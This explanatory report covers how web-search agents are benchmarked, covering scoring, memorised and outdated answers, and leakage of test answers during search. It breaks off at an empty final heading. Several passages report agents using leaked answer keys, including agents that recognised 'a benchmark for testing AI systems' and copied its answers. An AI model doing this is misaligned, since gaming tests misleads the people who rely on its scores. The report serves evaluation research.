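# Testing web-search agents with fresh and time-varying questions

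## What a web-search test is and why fixed questions wear out

A web-search agent is a language model that issues search queries, opens pages and decides what to do next based on what it reads. OpenAI, Google and other companies offer such agents as research assistants. To compare agents, researchers give them all the same questions, and a grader checks their answers against a key that the test's writers prepared. This works well for a while, but eventually models learn the answers, and some answers in the key become wrong as facts change.

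### How an agent searches

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) gives an example question from BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI released in April 2025. The question is about a short-lived television series of the 1990s, and its clues describe three of the actors. One was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and the third had a father who spent over thirty years in law enforcement. A single search is unlikely to answer the question. An agent might look for cancelled dramas of the decade, open a cast list, search for one actor's birthplace, find that it was Ohio, and move on to the next series. The agent uses what it reads to choose the next query, and the loop ends when it writes an answer instead of calling another tool.

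Experimenters choose which tools an agent gets and how many steps it can take. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave agents tools to search the web, fetch a page and run code, with up to ten results per search and a limit of 250 steps. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial research, allows 15 turns in its main analyses, after which the agent loses its tools and has to give its best answer. Agents also differ a good deal in how much they search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had agents answer BrowseComp questions from a stored collection of about 100,000 documents. GPT-5 and o3 made roughly 22 to 26 searches per question, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 made roughly 9 to 11. The models that searched more also got far more answers right, though they may well have been stronger in other respects too.

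Allabadi and colleagues tested Open Deep Research, an early open-source system with no loop. It turned each question into one query, opened the top result and answered from that page. It got none of 60 BrowseComp questions right. A version that broke each question into parts, searched repeatedly and gave a structured answer got 10% right. This is some evidence that the loop helps, but commercial systems from Anthropic and Google also scored zero on the same 60 questions, so many other things must matter too.

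### From answers to a score

Each answer usually gets one point if it is right and zero if it is wrong, and the agent's score is the average over all the questions. Because a right answer can have several spellings or date formats, testers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for this. For accuracy, the judge compares only the agent's final answer with the key, so an agent that found the answer by reading forty pages gets the same point as one that could have answered without searching.

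An agent's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers often run each question several times. Two common summaries of those runs are avg@k, the mean accuracy over k attempts, and pass@k, the share of questions the agent gets right at least once in k attempts. If an agent answers one question correctly in all four attempts and another in only one of four, its avg@4 across the two questions is 62.5% and its pass@4 is 100%.

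Pass@k comes from the testing of code-writing models, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate it from a larger number of attempts. If an agent makes n attempts at a question and c of them are right, then for that question

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. With eight attempts and two of them right, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. The estimate for the whole test is the average over its questions.

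An agent's pass@4 can be much higher than its avg@4. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, using search tools, had a pass@4 of 73.0% and an avg@4 of 60.4% on BrowseComp. If every question had given the model the same 60.4% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would have solved about 97.5% of them at least once in four attempts. It solved only 73%, so it must have kept solving some questions and kept missing others. Comparing one agent's pass@4 with another's avg@4 unfairly favors the first agent.

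### BrowseComp

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and many later tests either copy its style or are meant to fix its faults. OpenAI's earlier test, SimpleQA, asks for basic facts, and models with a fast browsing tool had already saturated it, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). For BrowseComp, OpenAI wanted questions with short answers that an agent would have to search tens or hundreds of websites to find.

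The question writers worked backwards from an answer, which was a person, place or thing, and added facts about it until nothing else seemed to fit. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the answer had to be one that up to five simple searches did not reveal and the leading models of the time could not find. If another person could find it within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

Questions made this way are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the television series may mean going through hundreds of casts, while checking a proposed series takes three look-ups. This is also a weakness, because an agent that can guess the series from memory skips the search and only has to do the look-ups.

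Working backwards has another drawback. The writer knows that the chosen answer fits the clues but cannot easily know that no other answer does. *Bathys* (2026) reports a BrowseComp question whose clues fit two people, only one of whom is in the answer key, as well as reference answers with spelling mistakes. In a sample of 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the version of the test that Chen and colleagues built, *FineVerify* (2026) reports ten (5%) with an inconsistency or more than one valid answer. The true rate is probably higher, since reviewers looked only at cases that an automatic check had flagged. Such errors were there from the start, but they matter more as scores rise, because they account for a growing share of the points that a high-scoring agent misses.

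Scores on BrowseComp have climbed. Allabadi and colleagues recount that when it was new, most systems got under 10% and the best about 50%. On August 11, 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 89.0% with a budget of 25 search turns. Agents surely search better now, but the questions and answers have also spread through papers, leaderboards and logs, a concern that *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) raises. With no search tools, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once in four attempts. The score alone doesn't show how much of the rise comes from better searching and how much from the spread of questions and answers.

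### Leaked answers and stale answers

A model's knowledge cutoff is the approximate date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually announce this date, but it is a rough guide. *Dated Data* (2024) compared the announced dates with models' knowledge of particular sources and found large gaps, partly because new collections of web pages contain many old copies of pages.

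Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find the dates at which their answers got worse. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The announced cutoff was therefore about right as an outer limit, but the model's answers had started to get worse almost two years earlier. Part of that earlier decline may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge, since the model declined to answer nearly half of the questions from the middle period.

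Training contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. It raises scores because the model can repeat an answer without searching for it. Even without contamination, a model can know an answer from an ordinary article in its training data.

A test goes stale when the world changes but its answer key doesn't, so right answers are marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the example of a test from 2023 that asks for the world's most populated country. The answer in its key is China, but the right answer in 2025 was India. They took the questions whose answers can change from five well-known tests of factual knowledge and looked up the current answers. By July 2025 the key was out of date for between 24% and 64% of those questions. They also counted how often a model was marked wrong for giving the current answer,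 which for GPT-4o-mini was on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, depending on the test.

These percentages count only questions whose answers can change, so the outdated share of a whole test is smaller. They are also somewhat noisy, because when annotators checked a sample of the looked-up answers against the evidence, about one in ten failed. A test's age is a poor guide to how outdated it is. BoolQ and Natural Questions both date from 2019, but their figures are 64% and 24%.

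Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, list leakage and obsolescence as separate flaws of fixed tests. They need separate fixes, because keeping an answer key secret doesn't keep it current, and correcting it regularly doesn't solve the problem of models that have already seen it. Leakage pushes scores up and obsolescence pushes them down, but the two errors can't be relied on to cancel out. Suppose two agents are given the population question and marked against the old key. One has memorised "China" from a leaked copy of the test. The other searches, finds a recent estimate and answers "India". The first agent gets the point, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order.

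BrowseComp suffers mainly from leakage. *LiveBrowseComp* describes a typical question as relying on fixed historical facts, such as what a certain school did in 2002 and 2003. Such facts rarely change, but a model can learn them in training.

### One museum, five kinds of question

The way a question refers to time largely determines how much either fault affects it. The table lists five ways a tester might ask, in December 2026, about the exhibitions of an imaginary museum.

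| Kind | Example | Can a model memorise the answer? | Can the key go stale? | Who does the upkeep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static question | Which exhibition opened the museum's new wing in 1998? | Yes | Hardly ever | Nobody, apart from correcting mistakes |
| Time-bounded question | Which exhibition did the museum open in October 2026? | Not until models train on text from that period | No, the period is over | Nobody, but the question loses its freshness |
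| Refreshed question set | The October question now; in March, a new one about February's opening | Each question in time, but a new one replaces it | Rarely, since each question covers a closed period | Writers, or a program, who produce and check every new batch |
| Time-varying question | Which exhibitions can visitors see at the museum today? | Only an old answer, which may or may not still hold | Yes, at the next opening or closing | Whoever finds the answer afresh for each test, or maintains a program that does |
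| Future-event question | Will the museum open its new sculpture hall by June 1, 2027? | No, while the outcome is open | There is no key until the outcome is known; after that it is fixed | Someone who waits, records the outcome and writes new questions |

When writing a test, it is easy to mistake a time-varying question for a static one. The answer to "What is the museum's largest exhibition ever?" changes when the museum puts on a larger one, even though the question seems to be about history. The population question went wrong in the same way, because the test had a fixed answer for something that could change.

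A model's remembered answer to a time-varying question goes out of date as fast as the subject changes. If the museum's current show runs for six months, an answer from memory can be marked correct for six months. Other answers change faster. Zhou and colleagues ask whether Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow, and a program reads the answer off the venue's website. The program found none on October 31, 2025, and three a day later, so no fixed answer key would have been correct on both days. The question still needs upkeep, because someone has to repair the program when the website changes.

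Time-bounded questions are the easiest to overrate. They prevent memorisation for some months, but whether a question is fresh depends on the model answering it. Pęzik and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o declined 99% of questions about events after October 2023, so it almost certainly could not have answered a news question about October 2024 from memory. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 on events up to the middle of November 2024, so it could probably have answered the same question without searching. The question therefore tests search in GPT-4o, but for Grok-4 it has become a static question like the one about 1998.

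The 335 questions of *LiveBrowseComp* depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built in the first half of 2026, and they too will become answerable from memory as developers train models on text from those months. Refreshing the question set delays this for as long as someone keeps supplying new questions. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses language models to search for new facts, write questions about them and replace questions that have been overexposed. Agents tested months apart may therefore have answered different questions.

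## How models come to answer search questions from memory

A model can answer a search question without searching if its training data contains the answer. For example, the static question about the imaginary museum asks which exhibition opened the museum's new wing in 1998. The training data may contain a copy of the test, with the question and answer side by side. It may contain a quiz that asks for the first show in the museum's 1998 extension, which is worded differently but has the same answer. Or it may contain a newspaper report of the opening, written by a journalist with no knowledge of the test. The model may be able to answer from memory in each case, but the newspaper report is by far the hardest to identify as a problem.

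Copies and paraphrases of a test clearly count as contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, also counts later discussion of a test and the source document behind a question. That would include the newspaper report, but it makes sense to treat the newspaper report separately because developers want models to learn from newspapers.

### Copies and paraphrases

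The clearest sign that a model's training data contained a verbatim copy of a test is that the model writes out the test's questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Each model got a few solved examples and one question from a test, and could keep writing after it answered. Base models naturally continue with more questions in the same format. Some of the questions they produced were others from the same test, word for word and with the right answers, although none of these were in the prompt.

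Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. A question counted only if its full text, any answer options and the reference answer all matched, so these figures leave out questions that a model was trained on but didn't fully reproduce.

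The paper then rescored the models with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This probably overcorrects, since the model could have solved some of those problems without having seen them. None of the 20 tests involves web search. The closest is perhaps TriviaQA, and no model reproduced more than 0.3% of its questions.

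Test material can also enter a model's training data later, when developers train it to work as an agent. The same paper examined Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, where agents do computer tasks and hidden scripts grade the results. A judge model found that on 9 of 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated a grading rule that was not in the instructions or anything else it had read so far. The judge found this on one task for the earlier Kimi K3. In one example, a task to harmonise a chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden script checks. This example is weak evidence by itself, because harmony textbooks also give ranges for choral voices. The difference between the two models is stronger evidence that test material entered the training data.

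Passages that amount to paraphrases of test questions are more common than copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They covered all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining data. They found at least one such passage for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces. Many of these passages probably did not come from the tests. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write very often.

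Such passages can raise scores whatever their origin. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and rose just as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. A second experiment used a more realistic amount, four reworded versions of each question per 10,000 training examples. Scores on the unseen half were still 10 to 11 points higher than after the same training without the reworded questions.

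There is less reason to expect this spillover with search questions. A model that has learned to solve one logic puzzle may get better at similar puzzles, but knowing a fact about the opening of one museum's wing doesn't help it answer a question about another museum. A paraphrase of a search question matters mainly because it gives away that question's answer.

### What text-overlap checks catch

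Developers try to keep tests out of their training data by searching for shared text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a typical check. The developers split every test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words), searched each training document for those runs, and removed the documents that matched. Short runs match many documents that don't contain the question, while long runs miss copies with a few words changed. The developers chose eight tokens rather than their tool's default of five.

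They checked their data against 208 tests and found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of it. But a tiny share of documents can cover a much larger share of a test. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's developers removed about 0.09% of their post-training samples, and those samples matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 tests they checked. Nvidia's method was also broader, as it picked out similar pairs of texts and had a judge model decide whether each pair was a real match.

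Plain overlap checks miss most paraphrases. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its check will not find paraphrased or translated questions. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published checks on the reworded duplicates they had found. No single check removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the checks together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. These checks can also miss exact copies. Olmo's developers had run such a check, yet one of their training sets contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles on which they reported scores. They have since fixed this.

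The newspaper report is a different problem because it isn't a copy of anything. Suppose it began, "The museum's new wing opened on Saturday with a show of Baltic glass." The longest run of words it shares with the test question is "the museum's new wing", which is too short to trigger the check, and a cleverer matching method wouldn't help much. To stop models from learning answers this way, developers would have to delete every page that helps to answer a test question. For the BrowseComp question about the 1990s television series, that might mean deleting dozens of ordinary pages about actors and their families, and the model would know less about the world. *LiveBrowseComp* likewise concludes that conventional checks can't detect this problem.

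### Reading a score drop after the cutoff

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behavior what it was trained on. *Excess Separability* describes one method that uses the order of a test's questions. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled orders, it was very likely trained on the test in that order. This method can detect verbatim copies of the whole list, but not newspaper reports that contain the answers.

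A more popular method sorts questions by date. If a model does better on questions from before its knowledge cutoff than on later ones, testers often conclude that the earlier questions leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. They had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 problems. The papers came out between May 2023 and June 2025, which covered the cutoffs of all eight models they tested. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, though they should have scored lower if they had been recalling the earlier papers. The later papers may have contained easier results.

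Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same papers, and the drop appeared. For three of the models it was between 0.7 and 2.3 points, so some of it could be noise. On an earlier collection of papers, three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Rewording could also remove a drop. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse after their cutoffs on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. After o4-mini rewrote the problem statements but not the solutions, there was no longer a clear drop. Rewording had a weaker effect on questions about events from Wikipedia, where GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0.

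So the absence of a drop doesn't show that a test is clean. Zhang and colleagues checked this with OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model with public training data. They picked 40 papers that were certainly in that data and used influence functions, a way of estimating which training documents contributed most to an output. Among 10,000 sampled documents, the method ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. The method therefore usually missed a real link to the training data when a model had written the question.

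With search questions, a drop in accuracy after a model's cutoff can also be mistaken for evidence of a leaked test. Pęzik and colleagues found that models know less about news from after their cutoffs, whether or not any test has leaked. A drop on factual questions is therefore good evidence that a model had been answering the older ones from memory, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the answers from a copy of the test or from a newspaper.

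According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording a question can raise or lower scores, so some drops that look like signs of contamination may just reflect sensitivity to wording.

### Three experiments on memory and search

*LiveBrowseComp*, published in May 2026, is best known for its new questions about recent facts, but it begins with three experiments on older tests. These measure how much agents rely on what they already know, without trying to determine whether a test leaked.

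The first was a closed-book test, in which models answer without search tools. Six models took four benchmarks this way: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the assistant benchmark GAIA, and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level academic questions. Closed-book pass@4 averaged 38.9 across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, ranging from 20.4 to 62.0. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH.

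The average is a little misleading for search tests, because Humanity's Last Exam mostly tests knowledge and reasoning. Models ought to do fairly well on it without tools, and for three of the six, adding tools raised the score by less than ten points. On BrowseComp, which is more informative, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without tools and 69.8 with them. With tools, it was only about three points behind MiniMax M2.5, which could answer more than twice as many questions without searching. Models can evidently score around 70 on BrowseComp with very different mixtures of memory and search.

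In its second experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* used BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed document collection, which labels the documents that support each answer. The experimenters removed all of these supporting documents from the search index, leaving only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could search as usual but could not find support for the right answer. The table gives each model's pass@4.

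| Model | No tools | Search, with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with a useless search engine than with none. MiniMax's closed-book score of 44.5 is something of an outlier, as the other five models scored between 19.7 and 25.5. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a chart of nine models in which the lowest closed-book score is 11%. The two columns may not cover exactly the same questions, since BrowseComp-Plus is a subset of BrowseComp and MiniMax has the same closed-book score for both. Such a mismatch could hardly account for an average gap of 20 points.

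The third experiment traced where agents got the ideas for their queries. A query counted as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if that information first appeared in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% later in the search. The experimenters also measured how often agents used a document they had retrieved that supported the answer. A document counted as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

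*LiveBrowseComp* takes all this as evidence of intrinsic knowledge dependence, meaning that an agent guesses an answer from memory and uses search mainly to confirm it. An agent with no good guess would then have little idea how to proceed. Agents also finished a noticeable cluster of BrowseComp questions within very few search turns, which is consistent with this explanation.

### How strong is the inference?

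The closed-book result is the most solid of the three, but a right answer doesn't prove that a model has memorised the test, or even that it firmly remembers the answer. The prompt told models to make their best educated guess when unsure, and guessing raises pass@4. Suppose a model could narrow every question down to ten candidates and picked one at random on each attempt. It would be right 10% of the time, but its pass@4 would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Closed-book avg@4 would help here, because it would be close to pass@4 if the models were mostly remembering and far lower if they were mostly guessing.

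This distinction matters less for judging BrowseComp as a search test, because either way the agent can score the point without finding anything. Some question writers therefore filter their questions with closed-book runs, in which a model answers without search. *SearchArt* (2026), which generates practice tasks for search agents, has a model try each question several times this way and favors the questions the model never gets right. The results depend on the model used, since another model may know the answers.

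The query tracing is harder to interpret, because a query that originates with the model need not be a guess at the answer. An agent that turns "a short-lived series of the 1990s" into a search for lists of cancelled dramas has added a sensible idea of its own. Human researchers also search for things they suspect. The low rate of evidence use looks worse for the agents, though some of the unused documents may have supported clues that the agent had already settled, or that it returned to more than three rounds later.

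Scores collapsed when the supporting documents were gone. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that a robust agent would have discounted the useless results and kept its plausible answer. But there are at least two other explanations for the low scores, and neither requires that agents normally search just to confirm guesses.

One possible explanation is that the remaining documents misled the agents. The hard negatives stayed in the index, and with the real evidence gone, they were the best matches for many queries. Research agents can be very vulnerable to misleading text. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents questions whose answers followed from several consistent records, then added one plausible document that directly stated a different answer. One GPT-5.4 agent's accuracy fell by 48 points. Hard negatives usually don't state a wrong answer that directly, so their effect is probably smaller.

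The other explanation is that the agents declined to answer, which scores zero just like a wrong answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets. The two systems it compared declined to answer 77% and 83% of the time on average, which the paper treated as the correct behavior. This is arguably right, because someone who asks a research assistant for a sourced answer may well prefer "I couldn't find it" to a guess.

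Part of the 20-point gap in *LiveBrowseComp* could also come from differences in its prompts. The closed-book prompt required a guess, while the default search prompt told agents to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Among search agents, only those that ran out of steps or context received an explicit instruction to answer.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) come closest to testing these explanations in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They took 557 questions that Wikipedia can answer and hid the articles containing each answer, so a right answer could only come from memory. In one condition, the search tool returned the best of the remaining passages, all of them useless. In another, it replied that it had found no reliable results. They sorted the outcomes into right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

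The useless passages did mislead agents, who copied something from a displayed passage in 65% of their wrong answers. Without those passages, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave up, and their refusal rate rose from 24% to 84% on average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost never gave up. They answered 37% of the questions correctly from memory when they saw useless passages and 39% when they saw none, so the passages rarely kept these two models from recalling a correct answer.

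A single sentence in the prompt made a much larger difference. When Chandradevan and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" rather than guess without evidence, its correct answers from memory fell from 42% to 22% on one of the two sets of questions, while the number of wrong answers hardly changed. This suggests that the difference between *LiveBrowseComp*'s two prompts is important, although Chandradevan and colleagues used much easier questions than BrowseComp's and the two studies had no models in common.

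A decisive version would run the models tested in *LiveBrowseComp* on the BrowseComp-Plus questions, with the same instructions in every condition and a required best guess at the end. The models would answer once with no search tool, once with a tool that always reports no results, and once with the hard negatives. If agents had merely been declining to answer, requiring a guess would bring all three scores close together. If the hard negatives had misled them, only the third score would be low. If scores were low even with the empty search tool, something about searching itself would be interfering with recall, perhaps the length of the transcript. Agents could also write down a guess before their first search, so that testers could count how often an agent started with the right answer and dropped it.

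Those runs would explain the collapse, but they wouldn't show how much agents depend on memory when the evidence is available. Questions on which the first guess was wrong are probably also harder to research, so comparing them with those guessed correctly wouldn't isolate the effect of memory. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) held the difficulty fixed in *SynthWorlds* by building two matching collections of about 6,000 documents, with the same facts and the same links between them. One used real names and the other invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale. They asked the same 1,200 questions about both. Memory helps only with the real names, so the difference between the two scores measures how much it helps.

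Without any documents, the models scored about 20 points out of 100 with real names and close to zero with invented ones. Search did not reliably close this gap. When models searched once before answering, the gap grew by 4 points for GPT-5-mini and about 1 point for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they alternated between searching and reasoning, it shrank by 5 and 10 points but didn't disappear. When models received all the documents they needed, they did at least as well with invented names as with real ones.

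Memory thus helped mainly with finding the right documents, roughly as intrinsic knowledge dependence would predict. However, part of the advantage may come from the search engine, because Gu and colleagues indexed the documents with a language model that may have handled unfamiliar names less well. Renaming the people and places in BrowseComp-Plus would allow the same measurement on BrowseComp's own questions, but the new names would have to be consistent across about 100,000 documents.

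## How answers leak while an agent searches

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent taking a test finds material derived from that test on the web. This can give the agent the answers even if the developer kept every copy of the test out of the model's training data. The model's knowledge cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the agent searches the web as it is on the day of the test, so a model trained in 2025 can find an answer key posted in 2026.

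The words "derived from the test" exclude ordinary evidence, such as a 1998 newspaper report that answers the question about the museum's new wing. An agent that finds the answer in that report has done the research the tester wanted, but an agent that gets it from a page copied from the test has not. These cases are easier to tell apart during a search than in training data, because the agent's log lists the pages it opened. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that came across a test's dataset in a public repository while researching factual questions. They remarked that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and copied the answers.

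### Counting copies on one website

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* and measured one form of it. In May and June 2025 they ran three agents from the AI search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any source's URL contained both "huggingface" and a short form of the test's name. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share datasets, and users had uploaded copies of tests there with the answers.

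The rate was about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam for all three agents, about 1% on SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. This check is crude because it uses only the address, not the content of the page. For example, a Hugging Face dataset about athletes would count as a match for Humanity's Last Exam, because "athlete" contains the exam's short form, "hle". More importantly, the check misses copies with unrelated names and everything on other websites. The rates also depend on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

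On Humanity's Last Exam, Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research over 20 points higher. The contaminated questions may simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, apparently in percentage points. This is much better evidence because it compares each question with itself, although blocking the site also removes any legitimate pages on it.

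The effect on the whole score is small. If accuracy falls by 15 points on 3.4% of questions, the score on Humanity's Last Exam falls by 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. That is well below the standard error from the choice of questions, which is about 0.9 points for an agent that gets a quarter of the 2,500 questions right. A half-point change couldn't have reversed the 2.2-point lead of OpenAI's o3 over o4-mini, which Han and colleagues cite as a narrow gap. The effect matters when two agents are nearly tied and only one of them can read the hosting site. Repeating the test won't remove that advantage, because the same agent benefits every time.

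### Switching off parts of the web

Han and colleagues also ran all the questions under four restrictions to see how much of the agents' accuracy came from each part of the web.

| What the agent could search | What the restriction isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything that search contributes, whether legitimate or not | Large drops on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, almost none on GPQA |
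| Everything except Hugging Face | The contribution of that one site | Small drops on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA |
| Only Hugging Face | How far that site alone can take an agent | Well below the date-limited search |
| Pages dated before the test's release | The contribution of later pages, including copies and discussions of the test | Below ordinary search on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, but well above no search |

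Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of that gain. The rest came from other websites, but papers, blogs and mirror sites can also contain test questions with their answers, so we can't tell from these runs how much of it came from honest research.

The date restriction should help, since nobody can copy a test before its release. The lower scores suggest further contamination from later pages, but the drop doesn't measure how much. Later pages also include new explanations of the same science, which an agent may legitimately use. Perplexity's filter also relies on the dates listed on pages, so it can let undated pages through.

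### From a suspicious address to a copied answer

An address alone doesn't show whether a page leaked anything, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished three levels of leakage in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. The mildest is benchmark metadata leakage, where the search results include addresses that point to a test or to a site that hosts test questions. They detected this by matching addresses against a list of patterns that includes all of GitHub and common words such as "test" and "question", so many of the matches were probably harmless.

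In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer. The detector measures the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, then divides its length by the length of the question. In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and its answer. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, flagged pages that paired long word-for-word stretches of the question with the right answer. When people checked 160 questions from one test, they found that the judge had caught 83% of the answer leaks with no false positives, so it probably undercounts them slightly.

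Wang and colleagues studied medical tests, whose questions circulate widely on revision sites. Their main agent was Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, which shows its full search history. The table gives the number of questions with an explicit answer leak, and the agent's accuracy with and without search.

| Test | Questions | With an answer leak | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
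| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72% | 87% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92% | 95% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73% | 76% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89% | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28% | 41% |

Agents use leaked answers when they find them. On MedMCQA, Tongyi's provisional answer was right 19% of the time when a leak occurred and 79% of the time one turn later. The 19% figure is somewhat too low because turns without a provisional answer counted as wrong. On four of the tests, an agent that had found the question's wording was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to come across the answer at each later turn as one that had not.

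Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where Tongyi scored 24.8% on the 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 with no suspicious addresses. But the two sets may differ in difficulty, and the same subtraction on MedQA and MedMCQA would suggest that contamination lowered scores. Only three of the 149 questions had an answer leak, and Tongyi got all three right. Marking them wrong would lower its score to 22.8%, so explicit answers can have added at most two points.

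The estimate is firmer for MedMCQA, which has far more leaks. Tongyi got about 95% of the leaked questions right and about 85% of the others. If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the others, the leaks added roughly 2.5 points to its score.

A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily inflate scores much. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so searching added only two points, including any gain from leaked answers. Valyu's agent, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, its leakage rate was 65% or 78% (the paper gives both figures).

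The PubMedQA result shows where the medical study's categories fit web-search tests badly. An abstract that existed before the test isn't derived from it, so it is closer to the 1998 newspaper report than to a stolen answer key. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure medical reasoning, so they count finding a question's source as a shortcut, but in a test like BrowseComp it is the task. For such tests, the clear cases of contamination are explicit answer leaks and pages that copy the question from the test.

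### Blocklists and log reviews

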